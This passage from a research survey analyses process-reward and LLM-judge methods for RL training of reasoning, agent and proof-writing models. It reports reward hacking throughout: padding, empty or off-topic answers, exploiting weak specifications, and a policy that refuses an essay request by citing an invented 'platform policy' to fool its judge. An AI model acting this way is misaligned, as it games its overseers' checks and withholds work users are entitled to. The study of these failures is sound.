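Other methods add advantages without this restriction. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) standardises its process scores over all steps in a group, so a step in a failed attempt can earn a positive process advantage. *PRPO* (2026) subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, then shifts the process advantages by the outcome advantage. It attributes the collapse of judge-only training to fluctuating process scores that give the policy conflicting signals.

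### VeriGate: step scores when every answer is wrong

PAPO doesn't help on problems where every rollout fails, which is probably one reason about 44% of its rollouts still had zero advantage late in training. VeriGate, which Agrawal and colleagues published in May 2026, uses a judge only when every rollout in a group fails. It is identical to GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and it adds nothing when every answer is right.

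When every answer is wrong, a classifier judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step. VeriGate sums the scores from each step to the end of the solution, then standardises those sums over all steps in the group:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_n

A_j = (c_j − group mean of c) / group standard deviation of c

The idea is that a good step should lead to more good steps. DeepSeekMath used the same operations in the opposite order, which matters because the judge's scores are never negative. The sums therefore shrink towards the end of a solution even if every step is equally good. If all the solutions in a group have three steps that each score 0.9, the sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training makes the last step less likely even though it scored as well as the others.

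The sums also reward padding, as they did in PURE's experiments. Suppose two failed solutions each have steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and one of them adds two empty steps that score 0.9 each. The wrong step gets −1.57 in the short solution and +0.13 in the padded one.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every sum in a group is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. They present this as protection against a policy that inflates its scores with a general style. But the proof doesn't cover padding. It also doesn't cover a style that adds the same amount to every step's score, because the early steps of long solutions then gain the most.

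The table shows average scores over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. "Product reward" means that a solution's reward is the product of its step scores.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without a judge | 26.6 |
| Product reward on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product reward only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7 |
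| VeriGate without summing later steps | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting when the judge acts made the largest difference, raising the average by 16.7 points for the product reward and by 6.1 points for VeriGate's own step credit. Once the judge was restricted, step-level credit averaged only about one point more than the cruder product reward. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues added the answer reward to every step's score on every problem, and found that increasing that reward's weight brought no consistent improvement.

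VeriGate's abstract reports gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter version, which are averages of the relative gains on each test. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC, where its score rose from 15.1 to 27.7. The lead over Dr. GRPO, which needs no judge, is only 1.2 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so these results are much less certain than PAPO's.

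The researchers also tested for reward hacking where it was most likely. They collected 2,969 MATH problems on which every rollout had failed after one pass of GRPO, and trained only on those. The policy trained with the product reward averaged 0.51 on the training judge and 0.03 on a second judge, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 on the training judge and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd. The first policy had clearly learned to score well with one judge, and VeriGate's had done this to a lesser extent. But under 2% of either policy's answers were right, so a better score from the second judge is weak evidence of better reasoning.

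The two policies were about equal on ordinary tests. They scored 36.4 and 35.0 on MATH-500, compared with 20.0 for GRPO trained on the same hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues give no scores for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training with the judge improved these policies or mainly kept them from getting worse.

### SGPO: partial credit up to the first error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, also use a judge only when every answer is wrong. Their method, SGPO, gives each failed solution partial credit for the part before its first error. The judge is a general language model with a reference solution in its prompt. It looks for the first clear mistake, and the share of steps before that mistake becomes the score s. The reward is

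r = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − γ)))

The paper gives the two constants as 10 and 0.5, but it is unclear which is which. If β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a solution that is sound up to the halfway point earns 0.5.

Suppose three failed solutions have five steps each, and their first errors are in steps 5, 3 and 1. The scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the rewards are 0.95, 0.27 and 0.01. Standardising the rewards gives advantages of +1.36, −0.35 and −1.01. Each advantage applies to the whole solution, so training makes the first solution's mistake in step 5 more likely, along with the four correct steps before it.

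The paper's own mathematics shows the price of this. Chen and colleagues analyse a problem with two steps, where p is the chance of getting the first step right and q is the chance of getting the second right after that. A solution with only the first step right earns 0.5 under SGPO and 0 under GRPO. With two rollouts per group, the expected push towards the right action at each step is proportional to:

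| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | p(1 − p)q | pq(1 − q) |
| SGPO | p(1 − p) | p²q(1 − q) |

Under GRPO, the policy rarely learns the first step if it usually fails the second, because q is small. SGPO removes the factor of q, but it slows learning of the second step by a factor of p. This is because a half-right solution scores higher than an entirely wrong one, so its mistaken second step is rewarded along with its correct first step.

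The researchers prove that if both chances start at one half, SGPO still has a higher chance of a full solution than GRPO after every update. After the first update, the figures are 0.290 for SGPO and 0.282 for GRPO. The proof assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. Step-level advantages like VeriGate's could in principle avoid the slower second step, but neither paper compares the two methods.

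In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used the judge only in the first three of twelve passes through a set of AIME problems from 1997 to 2023, reasoning that problems still unsolved after that were probably beyond the model. Judging added about 10% to the training time in those passes, or about 2.5% overall. The table gives average scores over nine mathematics tests.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | SGPO |
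|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.9 to 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

The range in the first row covers the best-tuned runs with four judges. The best result came with DeepSeek-V3, which is not specialised in long reasoning, so finding an error with a reference solution doesn't seem to need the strongest judge. With QwQ-32B as the judge, the average over four runs was 64.6, and taking the majority of four judgments raised it to 65.2. These averages are about 1 to 1.5 points above GRPO's single score of 63.7.

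*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* reported "consistent gains" across model sizes in its NeurIPS 2025 abstract. The March 2026 version says instead that improvements vary by test and depend on what the failed solutions contain. On OlympiadBench, for example, the first policy scored lower with SGPO than with GRPO, regardless of the judge.

SGPO should help most when failed solutions are mostly sound. Many are cut off before reaching an answer, because the distilled models write about 6,000 tokens per solution and the limit is 8,192. An answer check treats these solutions the same as nonsense, but SGPO can give them credit. If solutions go wrong in their first lines, the judge has little to tell them apart by.

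The number of problems each policy could solve at all is more informative than the averages. Given 16 attempts at each of 209 problems from five tests, the SGPO policy solved 180 and the GRPO policy 171. SGPO solved ten problems that GRPO did not, and missed only one that GRPO solved. This fits SGPO's purpose, which is to learn from problems for which the policy currently produces no right answers.

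In an offline experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only on groups in which every answer was wrong. Its AMC score rose from 64.2 to 69.5, compared with 66.9 after training only on right answers, so the model can evidently learn from failed solutions.

### CAPO: penalties for wrong steps in every group

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, let the judge act on every problem and give the answer check the larger weight. The judge is a general model with no special training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for the Qwen policies. It receives a reference solution and lists the wrong steps in a single pass. Each token's reward is

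R = 2 · (answer is right) − 1 · (token is in a wrong step)

A sound step gets a reward of +2 and a faulty step +1 if the solution's final answer is right, and 0 and −1 if it is wrong. A faulty step in a successful solution therefore gets a higher reward than a sound step in a failed one. CAPO then standardises the rewards over all tokens in the group.

In practice, CAPO may penalise few steps in solutions that reach the right answer. It instructs the judge to decide first whether the solution is correct, and to list wrong steps only if it isn't. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore loses reward only if the judge declares the whole solution incorrect.

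With four critiques per solution and a majority vote on each step, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8 on four mathematics tests, compared with 31.2 for GRPO. It averaged 34.4 with a single critique, so voting added little. When the same judge gave only a verdict on the whole solution, the average was 31.1. This suggests the benefit comes from locating the errors, not just from consulting a much larger model.

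The baseline is weak, however. The policy already averaged 31.3 before reinforcement learning, so outcome-only training had not improved its average. The learning rate was one-fiftieth of that used in the PAPO and VeriGate experiments. CAPO may learn better under those conditions, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a well-tuned GRPO run.

Xie and colleagues also varied the penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average over three tests was 30.2 with a penalty of 1, 29.5 with 2, and 26.2 with 5. With the largest penalty, the policy wrote longer solutions full of easy correct steps, and its reward per token rose while its accuracy fell.

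The size of the penalty makes no difference when every answer is wrong, because standardisation removes the scale. If a fifth of the tokens are in wrong steps, those tokens get an advantage of −2 and the rest get +0.5. CAPO then reinforces everything the judge did not flag, including filler.

### What each design blocks

The four designs differ in whether a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage, and in whether the judge's taste affects right answers.

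| Method | Positive advantage for text in a wrong answer | Judge ranks right answers |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Never | Yes |
| VeriGate | When every answer is wrong | No |
| SGPO | When every answer is wrong, early in training | No |
| CAPO | Mostly when every answer is wrong | Only if it calls one incorrect |

PAPO completely blocks the exploit that ruined its judge-only run, since a polished solution to a different problem earns nothing from the judge if its answer is wrong. VeriGate and SGPO allow such rewards, but only on problems that the policy can't yet solve. Once a group contains a right answer, the answer check determines the reward again. This limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive, and on a set of very hard problems the judge could still determine the reward most of the time. VeriGate and SGPO also give the policy no reason to prefer a derivation over a lucky guess.

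PAPO's judge can also influence the policy's writing style. Its scoring instructions encourage long solutions, because they give full marks only if every step is clearly shown and take off half a mark for omitted details. PAPO's solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens, while those from a policy trained with multiplied rewards stayed below about 1,700.

PAPO's solutions also included an explicit verification step more often, in 47.7% of the OlympiadBench problems that both policies solved, compared with 22.7% after outcome-only training. In one, the policy solved log₂(log₂(2x − 2)) = 2 and substituted its answer, x = 9, back into the equation. A check like this can catch a mistake, so the habit is probably useful. But the judge might reward a sentence that only claims to check the answer, and these percentages don't distinguish such claims from real checks.

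Tan and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators on 332 right answers to MATH-500 problems. The judge gave the same score as the human majority 94.6% of the time, with almost no difference between short and long solutions. However, those solutions came from the model before training had rewarded it for satisfying the judge. Repeating the comparison on the trained policy's solutions would show whether the judge's scores had become too high. Applying Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test only to right answers would also show this.

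## A video-editing agent: judging each turn of a long task

An unnecessary step in a mathematics solution often does little harm beyond adding text, but an agent that works through tools usually has a limited number of turns, so unnecessary steps can prevent it from finishing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers while a judge scored every turn. With the judge's weight held constant, the agent earned more and more reward from the judge, but by the end of training it often ran out of budget before delivering a result.

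### The editing tasks

Zhao and colleagues made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They kept 81 tasks from six films the agent had not trained on for testing. The tasks follow four stages of an editor's work.

| Task type | What the agent does | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the right shots from 21 to 36 candidates | Overlap with the shots in the real trailer |
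| Narrative Sequencing | Puts the shots in order | Agreement with the trailer's order |
| Rough Cut | Sets where each shot starts and ends | 40% timing, 60% a language model's grades |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video | A language model's grades only |

On the last two task types, Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the finished work, so "outcome-only" training already relies on a learned judge, but one that evaluates only the result.

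The policy is Qwen3.5-9B, which can process text and images. It has a command line and eight tools for tasks such as viewing frames and measuring sound. A turn is one response from the policy, which may include several tool calls. The agent has at most 100 turns, and the amount of text is also limited. If it doesn't deliver the required file, it scores zero.

### What the judge rewards

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges the turns in blocks of ten. It receives the task, the agent's actions, the tools' output and up to 16 images, but not the agent's private reasoning. It gives each turn +1, 0 or −1, or abstains if it lacks evidence. Each turn's score is the average of three judgments.

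A turn scores +1 if it finds new, relevant information, makes a verified correction or clearly advances the edit. It scores 0 for routine file operations and plain status reports, and −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something or persistent repetition. Repetition counts as persistent only if the agent runs the same shell command with matching output in three consecutive turns, so an agent that looks at slightly different frames each time could avoid the penalty.

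The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and each turn's advantage is

A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

The weight λ is 0.5. The outcome term is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The process term standardises the turn's score against the scores of the same-numbered turns in the other attempts. As in PAPO, the two terms are separate advantages, but here failed attempts can also receive process advantages.

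Comparing turns that have the same number across attempts can discourage the agent from finishing. Suppose seven attempts use turn 30 to find something new and earn +1, while the eighth ends there with a plain status report and earns 0. The final turn's process advantage is −2.47, which lowers its total advantage by 1.24. If that attempt's outcome is about average for its group, training makes the agent less likely to end at that point. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but it would push the agent in the direction they observed.

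### More inspection, fewer finished edits

Each training run lasted 50 updates. The table gives test scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four attempts at each task.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Judge, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
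| Judge, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 for outcome-only training. On Content Selection, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one.

The agent's behavior in the tests shows what went wrong:

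| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Turns with self-correction phrases | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 17.7% | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Judge, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 24.8% | 44.1% |
| Judge, weight reduced to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 36.0% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, 44.1% of attempts hit a limit, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. The change was greatest on the three shorter task types, where the untrained agent took 15 to 22 turns and the agent trained with the fixed weight took 70 to 85.

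Zhao and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the judge encouraged the agent to inspect the footage, reason and reflect. They think these habits probably helped at first, but the agent later used its budget on them instead of finishing the task.

The evidence supports the part about inspection better than the part about reflection. The judge couldn't see the agent's private reasoning, so it couldn't reward it directly. The agent trained with a shrinking weight also reasoned at greater length and used more phrases such as "wait" or "my mistake", but it usually finished. The two agents differed more clearly in their tool calls. The fixed-weight agent made 66 more calls per attempt than the other but received only 14 more images.

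In the mathematics experiments, policies often got good scores from the judge by giving empty replies or solutions to other problems. The video-editing judge could have been right about nearly every turn, because another look at the footage may well reveal something new. But the scoring rules did not penalize using up a turn, so a more accurate judge might not have prevented the failure.

### Reducing the judge's weight to zero

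To keep the early benefit, Zhao and colleagues held λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30. At update u in between, the weight is

λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

The weight falls to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 onwards, the policy trains on the outcome alone. This run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the comparison between the two agents is fairly clean because their training was identical up to that point.

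On the three shorter task types, the agent averaged 0.568, nearly the same as the 0.559 for outcome-only training. It did better on Narrative Sequencing and slightly worse on the other two. On Fine Cut, it gained 0.141 over the untrained model, while outcome-only training gained 0.050. It also continued to view many more images than the outcome-only agent, even after it was no longer rewarded for inspecting footage.

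*From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) uses a different kind of step reward, but it gives a general reason for removing such rewards completely. An added reward can change which behavior scores best overall. Lowering its weight reduces that distortion, but only a weight of zero restores the original training goal.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues trained each version once, with the same random seed, and the Fine Cut result comes from 26 tasks. Testing the agent four times on each task reduces the noise from variation in its answers, but doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

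### Why Fine Cut may be different

Fine Cut takes more turns than the other tasks. After outcome-only training, the agent averaged 65 turns on it, compared with 32 to 38 on the others. Attempts at Fine Cut also mix good and bad turns more evenly. When the process judge scored the untrained agent's work, it rated 16.7% of Fine Cut turns positive and 35.8% negative. On the other task types, it rated 43% to 55% positive and 9% to 12% negative.

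The researchers measured this mixture for each attempt as

2 · min(positive turns, negative turns) / (positive turns + negative turns)

The result is 0 if the non-neutral turns are all good or all bad, and 1 if they are evenly split. Fine Cut averaged 0.651, and the other types averaged between 0.297 and 0.390. A judge that can tell good turns from bad ones should therefore help more on Fine Cut.

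This explanation is plausible, but four task types are too few to test it. Fine Cut is also the only one that involves sound and a rendered video, and the only one whose outcome score comes entirely from a language model. That model and the process judge are both Gemini models, so shared preferences could account for some of the gain. Varying the length of one task type would be a better test.

The judge also had less room to lengthen the work on Fine Cut, where the untrained agent already used 87 turns and the fixed-weight agent used 85. This may be why even training with the fixed weight beat outcome-only training there.

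### Could the timing be chosen in advance?

Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 for their schedule after looking at the reward curves from the fixed-weight run, including the falling outcome reward. They don't report results for any other interval or give a rule for choosing one. Another task, judge or learning rate could need a different schedule.

This is less of a problem in practice because the method computes the outcome reward anyway, so a developer can watch it, return to an earlier checkpoint when it starts to fall, and continue from there without the judge. This wastes part of a training run and only works if the outcome reward is trustworthy. The number of turns and the share of attempts cut off might also give a warning without any grading, but the study doesn't test whether the warning would come early enough.

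Zhao and colleagues also tried giving advice at each turn instead of scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested each next action to a frozen copy of the original model, and the policy learned to match that copy's word probabilities without seeing the suggestions. The overall score fell from 0.284 to 0.044, and the agent stopped after about 12 turns on average. Text from a judge had helped in STRIDE, where the answer check still supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues' advice-based training used no outcome reward and only one attempt per task instead of eight.

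### Results with other agents

Other 2026 studies don't consistently find this failure, even with a fixed weight. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* also trained a desktop agent with a process weight of 0.5. The agent completed 34.5% of its test tasks, averaged over three test runs, compared with 30.4% after outcome-only training. With step scores from another judge, *SeekJudge* (2026), the agent completed 31.4%.

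*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for an agent that operates Android phones. Step rewards, again with a fixed weight of 0.5, raised its success rate from 54.3% under outcome-only training to 62.3% and shortened its average attempt from 21.0 steps to 18.4. Of four weights tested between 0.1 and 1.5, 0.5 worked best.

Both methods give less credit for work that adds nothing. The desktop agent's judge gives a redundant action at most 0.2 out of 1, then multiplies that by a score for the group of actions it belongs to. Hao and colleagues give a bonus only for steps that establish a new fact relevant to the task. The desktop agent also had a limit of 30 steps, which left less room for unproductive actions. These differences may explain why neither agent collapsed, although Hao and colleagues say they have not tested longer training.

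Zheng, Mo and colleagues (*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, 2026) found mixed results for step rewards on Android tasks. Their 7-billion-parameter agent completed 36.2% of tasks with step rewards and 39.7% with an outcome reward, while their 3-billion-parameter agent completed 27.5% and 26.7%. They warn that rewarding actions that work but don't advance the task can leave an agent stuck in poor habits, which is close to what happened in the video study.

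Their own method rewards the agent for reaching milestones taken from successful attempts and shrinks this reward as training continues. The larger agent reached 44.0% with this method. The result is consistent with the argument for reducing a step reward over time, but the milestones probably account for some of the gain.

Another option is to limit the reward from the start. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) worried that a coding agent could run the same test command again and again to satisfy a judge that looks for repeated attempts at a fix, so they added programs that detect repeated or empty commands. These programs can only penalise a step, so the agent can't earn extra reward from them.

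They also limited how much the judgment of each stage could change the reward. Success is worth +1 and failure −1, and a stage judgment adds or subtracts 0.5 after a success but only 0.2 after a failure. Before any penalties for repetition, a badly judged stage of a successful attempt therefore earns 0.5, while a well-judged stage of a failed one earns −0.8. The video-editing study had no such safeguard, so a turn could have a positive advantage even if the agent never delivered a video.

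## Proofs and open-ended tasks: judges where no answer can be checked

In the video-editing study, a language model graded the finished trailers because no program could. Proofs written in ordinary language are also hard to grade by program. The problem usually states the conclusion, so a wrong proof ends on the same line as a right one, and checking that line can't distinguish them. Open-ended requests, such as essays or advice, have many acceptable responses, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the quality of a response can depend on context and preferences.

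Proofs and open-ended tasks have no answer to check, so researchers can't train a model on them by rewarding only correct final answers. They can only compare one judge with another. The policy in *ScalePRM* also trained without known answers, but its test problems had them, so the researchers could measure whether it had improved. Evaluation on proofs and essays usually depends on a judge too.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the judge's reasons

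DeepSeek avoided learned judges when it trained R1 to reason, but it could not avoid them for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a judge and then a policy that writes proofs.

The judge receives a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds, then scores the whole proof 1, 0.5 or 0 by the same standards as PAPO's judge. It is instructed to go through the key steps in writing, but it is not strictly a step judge because it returns a single score.

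Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The judge then trained with GRPO on the reward

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s′ is the judge's score, s is the mathematician's score, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on whether the flaws the judge lists are real. If a mathematician scored a proof 0, the judge gets full reward for predicting 0, even if it invented every flaw it listed. RL Tango similarly did not check its judge's step labels.

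To close this gap, Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians graded a set of the first judge's analyses, and the second judge learned to predict those grades. It checks whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, then multiplies the first judge's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_score is the term 1 − |s′ − s| from before. A right score that rests on invented flaws now earns little or nothing.

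With this reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second judge measured that quality, and the first judge had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise could come from analyses that only look convincing. Grades from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

### A reward for admitting flaws

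When Shao and colleagues asked a policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the judge easily found flaws. They therefore trained the policy on both tasks together. Its reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta)

Here s is the judge's score for the proof, R_score measures how close the policy's own score is to s, and R_meta is the second judge's grade for the policy's assessment. The table assumes a perfect grade from the second judge.

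| Judge's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets a much smaller reward for honestly reporting failure than for a correct proof. This smaller reward matters most when every attempt at a problem fails. If the model admits the failure in four of eight failed attempts and denies it in the other four, GRPO gives the honest attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the policy still learns from the group.

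The formula could also encourage giving up. Suppose a policy can't tell its good proofs from its bad ones and always claims success. Its average reward then equals its chance of being right. If it instead writes a hopeless proof and admits it, it gets 0.24, so giving up yields a higher average reward on any problem it would solve less than 24% of the time. Shao and colleagues don't report this behavior, and a policy that can find its own errors would gain less from it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra learned to write proofs without the self-assessment term, with the two weights set to 1 and 0.

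### Keeping the judge up to date

As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find, and the judge needs new training examples. Mathematicians labelled them at first. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure took over:

1. The judge analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the second judge checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
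3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to a mathematician.

Repeating the analysis helps when the judge detects a flaw only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding it, sixteen analyses all miss it only about 3% of the time. But extra analyses don't help with a kind of flaw the judge never detects. The flawed proof gets a 1, and the next judge learns to approve that kind of flaw. Shao and colleagues checked a sample and found that the automatic labels agreed well with mathematicians' judgments, but they give no figure.

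In each round, the policy also starts as a copy of the newly trained judge. Plesner and colleagues found that a grader could harm a policy that started as a copy of it, presumably because the two miss the same errors. Their grader was a much smaller model, so it is unclear how far their finding applies here.

### What the policy achieved in 2025

Shao and colleagues first tested the policy on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. It scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. However, the scores came from DeepSeek's own judge, which DeepSeek had used to train this policy but not the other two models.

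Mathematicians graded the more important tests. The policy fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It fully solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

These proofs came from a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. The results are good evidence that the model could tell sound proofs from flawed ones. They don't show how much the second judge or the self-assessment contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a policy without them.

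The results were near the frontier in November 2025, but AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. In 2026, for example, OpenAI constructed a solution to the equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time under a smooth outside force.

### Do formal proof checkers replace these judges?

A formal proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a special computer language. A policy that writes in this language can again be trained on outcomes alone, because a proof either passes or fails. Lean can also replace a step judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback to reward both the whole proof and each tactic (a single command in the proof).

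Ordinary proofs need translating into formal code first. AI systems can now do this well, but slowly. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes translating several research results with AI agents. Three of the translations took 36 to 48 hours each and ran to between 208,000 and 414,000 lines of code. A single update of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 solutions, and translating them one after another at 36 hours each would take about two years. Olympiad proofs are far shorter and agents can work in parallel, but translating proofs during training would still take a lot of computation.

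The formal statement also has to match the intended one. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a mathematics blog, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The article also notes that a natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

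During training, a policy can exploit such slips. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tests a program against a formal specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The checker made no mistakes, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

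For mathematics, a person could write each formal statement once, before training. Even then, a successful translation doesn't show that the original proof was right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a translator can change an argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its fluid-flow result does not follow the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem. But if a translator repaired gaps in a policy's proof during training, the policy would get full reward for a flawed proof. One judge made a similar mistake when it rewarded empty research proposals after filling in the missing idea itself.

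Formal checkers are the better choice for policies that write formal proofs, and for confirming important results. For training on ordinary proofs, developers still used language-model judges in 2026. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small policy that first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with GPT-OSS-20B as its judge. The researchers chose that judge partly for its speed. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses DeepSeekMath-V2 as a yes-or-no judge for another policy. The paper describes this reward as closer to the real goal than an answer check, but says it takes more compute and is "more vulnerable to judge artifacts".

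### Open-ended requests: do reasoning judges resist hacking?

No formal checker exists for an essay. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning makes a judge safer to train against on tasks like essay writing. Their reference judge, a large open model called GPT-OSS-120B, gave scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 responses to a wide range of requests. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores.

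Some of these smaller judges gave only a score. Others first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, where a predicted score ŝ earned

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

so a prediction three points off still earned 0.89. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 updates. With a reasoning judge, a run took about 120 hours and needed as many processors for the judge as for the policy.

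The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the reference judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and what then happened to the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
| 14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell as training continued |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell as training continued |
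| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies hacked the score-only judges at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their scores from the training judge rose close to 9 while their scores from the reference judge kept falling. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested. As in the mathematics experiments, agreement on a fixed test set didn't reliably predict which judges would fail, since the judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that did.

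The policies trained with the 4B and 8B judges that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning seemed to do much better. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly at first, then sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 updates.

### What the successful policies had learned to write

Liu and colleagues read 100 responses by the most successful policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found the same trick throughout. In one case, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, saying that "platform policy" did not allow it to write essays. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, praised its refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

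The trick also fooled the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In its reasoning, it treated the invented policy as a real rule and concluded that the refusal was right, and it gave the response 9 out of 9. It already had instructions to look for text designed to win a high score and to treat such text as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

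It also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical requests.

A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. The policy supplemented the user's request with requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other response for missing them.

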